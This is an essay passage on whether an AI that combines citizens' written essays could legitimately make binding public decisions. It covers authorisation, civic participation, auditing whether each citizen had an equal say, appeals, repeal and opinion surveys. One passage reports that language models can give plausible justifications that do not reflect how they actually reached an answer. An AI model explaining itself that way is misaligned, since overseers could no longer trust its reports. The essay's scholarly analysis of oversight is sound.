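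4. So a closer match is not enough to make the verdict binding.

Lazar and Manuali list six things that democratic procedures achieve, none of which is simply a match between preferences and policy. Three are valuable in themselves: treating citizens as equals, making power answerable to them, and giving them a part in public life. The other three are useful effects: rivals accept defeat and look for compromises, people change their views by dealing with one another, and decisions draw on what many people know.

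Revel and Pénigaud mention Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer called Multivac has so much data about the population that it interviews only one "voter of the year" before deciding who should govern. If Multivac always picked the candidate most people would have voted for, the outcome would be the same as in an election, but the citizens would not have chosen anyone.

Summaries raise a smaller version of the problem, because the side they disfavour needs a reason to trust them. Lazar and Manuali cite a test in which language models analysed public comments on AI policy for a US agency and often changed the comments' meaning in subtle but significant ways. Officials misread comments too, but different officials make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, whereas one model could repeat the same mistake in every consultation in the country. Lazar and Manuali also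 doubt that politics lacks proposals, so they expect little from models that suggest new compromises. Whether rivals accept a compromise depends mostly on what each side wants and how strong it is, and participants in experiments so far had little at stake.

The best reply is that citizens could authorise the procedure itself. A town might vote to let an aggregator set bus timetables for three years, after which the power would lapse unless voters renewed it. A resident who lost her bus would then have the same kind of reason to accept the decision as she has to accept a central bank's interest rate. She didn't vote on the rate, but an elected parliament gave the bank its powers. Majority voting itself gives a persistent minority much less reason to accept defeat, as Lazar and Manuali acknowledge. Where the same 40 percent of a town would lose 20 majority votes in a row, an aggregator that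 considered how much each issue mattered to people might let them win several.

Authorisation requires voters to understand what they are authorising and to be able to withdraw their authorisation. Revel and Pénigaud doubt that either condition would hold, arguing that nobody can give informed consent to a process nobody can explain, and that once people regard an AI as wiser than themselves, no one will feel qualified to overrule it. Neither worry seems decisive for bus timetables, which passengers can judge from experience, but both are much more serious for criminal law or war.

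### How politics forms citizens

Another objection is that people learn to govern themselves by sharing responsibility for decisions and living with the results, and that sending preferences to an aggregator involves neither. A country run this way might therefore have good policies while its citizens gradually lose the ability to govern it.

The Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* argues that taking part in political decisions trains citizens. Its main example is ancient Athens, where about 30,000 men, a little over a tenth of the population, had political rights. They could vote in an assembly that met about 40 times a year, and most spent a year on a council of 500 chosen by lot. A few administrators would have made decisions faster, but without giving citizens this training. Alexis de Tocqueville similarly thought that juries made more legal errors than judges but taught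 people to take responsibility for their actions.

People also form many of their political views in groups, which can reach agreements that their members did not start with. ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota, includes Muslim centres, churches, child-care workers and rural residents. When the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, its progressive Christians were furious, while the Muslim members and several other groups supported the ruling. Leaders who had met regularly for years kept the coalition together by negotiating. The next year it helped to pass a large package of social legislation, whose supporters had a majority of only one in the state senate. Essays written in the summer of 2022 could have accurately recorded the disagreement about abortion, but not the agreement to stay together, because that came out of the negotiations.

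In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how the United States spent a decade settling on a formula for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but they had to include patients and donor families. Most people could accept the result, though few got exactly what they wanted. The kidney experiment by Freedman and colleagues surveyed 289 people online just once, but those people had not argued with anyone whose life depended on the weights.

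Defenders of essay ballots can answer that elections do little to develop people as citizens either. A person who ticks a box every four years is not governing herself as an Athenian did. An essay may demand more of her, because she must decide what she would give up for a late-night bus. Revel and Pénigaud favour tools that ask a citizen to justify her view and that show her contrary facts and other people's testimony before she submits it. She would also avoid the pressure from confident or high-status speakers at a public meeting.

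Lazar and Manuali think the most important part would still be missing: meeting people one disagrees with and adjusting one's views in response. The Cosmos Institute accepts that AI can help residents find allies or understand a planning document, but denies that any AI can provide the experience of sharing responsibility for consequences. These objections have merit, but they apply more to replacing juries, councils and parties than to replacing ballots. A town could collect essays and keep all three, provided it left them something to decide, since council members would learn little from only watching an AI combine the essays.

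### Whether there is a collective will to discover

An AI that works out what the people want seems to need an answer that is already there in the essays. Revel and Pénigaud deny that there is one. Their argument is roughly this:

1. An AI can discover what the people want only if they collectively want something definite before anyone applies a procedure.
2. Defensible procedures give different results from the same preferences, and the preferences themselves depend on how someone asks for them.
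3. So any result is one reasonable picture of the public among several.
4. Anyone who treats that picture as the will of the people implies that its opponents are resisting their own will.

Secret and public ballots illustrate the second premise. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while a public one makes them answer to their neighbours. The same people may vote differently in each case, and it is hard to say which result reflects what they really want.

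Revel and Pénigaud compare AI summaries to a compass, which helps people find a direction, rather than a surveyor's marker, which fixes a point. A good summary should respond to real changes in opinion, but it can be wrong. They borrow Habermas's distinction between informal and formal tracks of politics, and want AI to help on the informal track, where people in cafés, unions and newspapers raise problems and test arguments. Parliaments and courts, on the formal track, turn some of this into law and have to justify it publicly.

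Election results bind everyone, even though elections don't discover a pre-existing will either. If that disqualified the aggregator, it would disqualify parliament too. Revel and Pénigaud raise this objection themselves and answer that voters in an election can understand how votes are combined, share control equally, and hold the winners responsible. So the lack of a collective will doesn't by itself rule out a binding aggregator, but it does rule out defending one by claiming that the AI has found what the people want.

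A council could present the result as the outcome of a procedure the town had agreed to use, rather than as what the whole town wanted. It could also publish the share of essays that opposed the result and the plans that other reasonable rules would have chosen. A mayor would then find it harder to claim that a narrow result spoke for everyone.

### Checking that everyone had an equal say

After a close vote, the losing side can ask for a recount. Each ballot adds one vote to one pile, so anyone who can count can confirm that the richest resident had no more say than the poorest. Revel and Pénigaud think this kind of transparency is essential to legitimacy. They argue that citizens are entitled to confirm that they had an equal say, and that they can't do so when a language model weighs their essays.

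Officials could test the AI by swapping the names on two essays, or shuffling the order in which it reads them, and checking whether the result changes. If it doesn't, they know that the AI ignores names and order, but not that it gives equal attention to what people wrote. A stricter test would remove each essay in turn and run the AI again on the rest. With 10,000 essays of 500 tokens each, the AI would read about 5 million tokens per run and 50 billion in the full test. If removing Ann's essay changes the policy and removing Ben's does not, Ann may have had too much influence or a better idea, and the test wouldn't show which.

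Collins, by contrast, argues that forceful people dominate ordinary conversations, while software could measure and enforce how much weight each person gets. He admits that designers would have to choose among conflicting measures of fairness.

His reply is more convincing if the town splits the process into two steps. First, the AI turns each essay into a record that its author can inspect, such as a score for every plan. Then a published formula combines the records, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The opaque step deals with only one citizen's essay at a time, and that citizen is the person most likely to notice a mistake. Lazar and Manuali similarly contrast a mathematical rule that people can inspect with a model's statement that they may be unable to reproduce.

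An equal say is easiest to check when essays are written in code, because anybody can rerun them, and hardest to check under promptocracy, because one model simply produces an answer from everything citizens wrote. Anyone who demands a checkable equal say therefore also has a reason to prefer Wolfram's earlier versions to his 2024 one.

### Rules whose consequences nobody can foresee

Wolfram's own doubts are more about prediction than legitimacy. Some processes have shortcuts. For example, you can find the day of the week a million days from now without counting the days. A million divided by seven leaves a remainder of one, so that day will be the same weekday as tomorrow.

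Other processes appear to have no shortcut. Rule 30, a simple program that Wolfram studied in the 1980s, starts with a row of black and white cells and produces each new row from the one above. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell below takes the colour of the left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. Starting from a single black cell, the pattern looks largely random. In 2019, Wolfram offered prizes for answers to basic questions about it, including whether there is a real shortcut for finding the colour of a distant cell in the centre column. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to run it.

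Wolfram argues that no finite set of principles, however large, can settle every case an AI will meet. He draws an analogy with Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. There may also be no way to tell whether the principles contradict one another or leave some questions open. An AI that passes every test may still do something unexpected after an earthquake unlike any before. Wolfram therefore said in 2019 that a constitution for AIs would be as messy as human law and would need patches. He told Mangu-Ward that an AI restricted to behaviour people can predict would be unable to do very much.

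Human law has the same gap. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the well-known example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It is unclear whether roller skates or a toy car count as vehicles, so a court has to decide when the question comes up. Wolfram also points out that no one can prove a human leader will never do something crazy. He suggests that people still find human leaders more comforting because leaders also feel the effects of their mistakes. Irreducibility alone is therefore a weak objection to AI in particular.

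The practical differences between an AI and a court matter more. An AI could apply a faulty principle thousands of times before anyone noticed, whereas a court might have applied it in only a handful of cases. But officials can test an AI on old or invented cases before relying on it, which they can't do with a judge. These tests won't cover every possible case, because twenty yes/no circumstances can combine in more than a million ways, and 10,000 tests would cover about 1 percent of them.

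Checking a decision is also often easier than predicting it. People may not know in advance which budget the AI will propose, but a short program can confirm that the budget balances and gives the women's shelter at least $1 million. The program can't check whether the shelter will run out of beds in two years, because that depends on events outside the budget.

### Policies that change too often

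An aggregator that keeps track of everyone's wishes could also change decisions too easily. If it kept readjusting them, as Wolfram expects, people would lose track of what had been decided and find it hard to finish anything. Suppose a tram takes five years to build and the AI reconsiders it every week. Even if support has only a 1 percent chance of falling below half each week, independently of other weeks, the tram has about a 7 percent chance of keeping its majority for all 260 weeks.

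Elections avoid this partly because they are rare. A town could get a similar effect by requiring 55 percent opposition to stop a project once work has begun, or by making opponents wait six months and show that they still have a majority. A delay would also filter out some temporary opinions. But these rules would also make it harder to stop a bad project.

Sometimes a quick reversal is essential. In 427 BC, the Athenian assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled. It changed its mind the next day, and a second ship arrived just in time to prevent the massacre. Collins suggests that different circumstances call for different speeds, which seems right. But somebody would have to decide in advance which decisions could change overnight.

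### Explanation, appeal, repeal and human approval

If nobody can foresee every mistake, a binding aggregator needs reliable ways to correct them. Asking the AI for its reasons isn't enough, because Revel and Pénigaud warn that language models can produce plausible justifications for almost anything, and these may not describe how the model reached its answer. Officials can test an explanation by removing the text it cites and running the AI again. For example, if the AI's explanation for choosing a minibus is that 300 residents wrote about loneliness, officials can remove those passages. If the AI still chooses the minibus, those passages were not decisive.

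A citizen should be able to appeal if the AI misread her essay, which she can show by comparing what she wrote with the AI's record of it. She should also be able to appeal if a decision violates her rights, even if the AI read everyone's essay correctly. People would have to hear these appeals, because a second copy of the same model would probably repeat the error. They would also need the power to suspend the decision until they rule on the appeal.

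Citizens also need a way to repeal a decision or switch off the aggregator without going through it. If they could ask for repeal only in their essays, the AI would have to judge whether they wanted it. An ordinary yes/no vote would work, but the town would have to keep its electoral roll and polling stations. It would also need officials who could still draw up a budget without the AI.

Human approval would give the public someone to hold responsible. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a language model can't be answerable for a decision as an official can, because it has no principles that matter to it and faces no liability. Voters can remove a councillor who approves a bad decision. But her approval means little if she has no time to disagree. If the AI sends her 400 decisions in a 40-hour week, she has six minutes for each. She would also need access to the evidence and some protection when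 she refuses, since approving whatever the AI recommends will usually be safer for her career.

### What people say they would accept

One purpose of a democratic procedure is to get losers to accept defeat, so it matters whether people would accept such decisions, even though that is a separate question from whether they should.

In a survey published in 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they felt about giving some of the seats in their national parliament to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51 percent were in favour. Support reached 66 percent in Spain, while 69 percent of people in the United Kingdom were opposed. The question compared AI with existing politicians, so some of the support may reflect a low opinion of those politicians.

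In an experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people in Germany to judge different ways of making decisions in the European Union. Participants considered decisions by an AI alone the least legitimate. When politicians and an AI decided together, participants rated the process and its results about as highly as those of the existing system, but they still thought the existing system gave citizens more say.

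Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany about taking part in political discussions. People were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and they expected its quality to be lower. The difference depended partly on how they felt about AI in general. If the same held for essays, people who distrust AI would be less likely to write one, and a disproportionate share of the essays would come from people who like it.

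None of these studies covered an AI that works from citizens' own essays. Participants also judged systems they had only read about, and people who had lost a bus service because of an AI's decision might answer differently.
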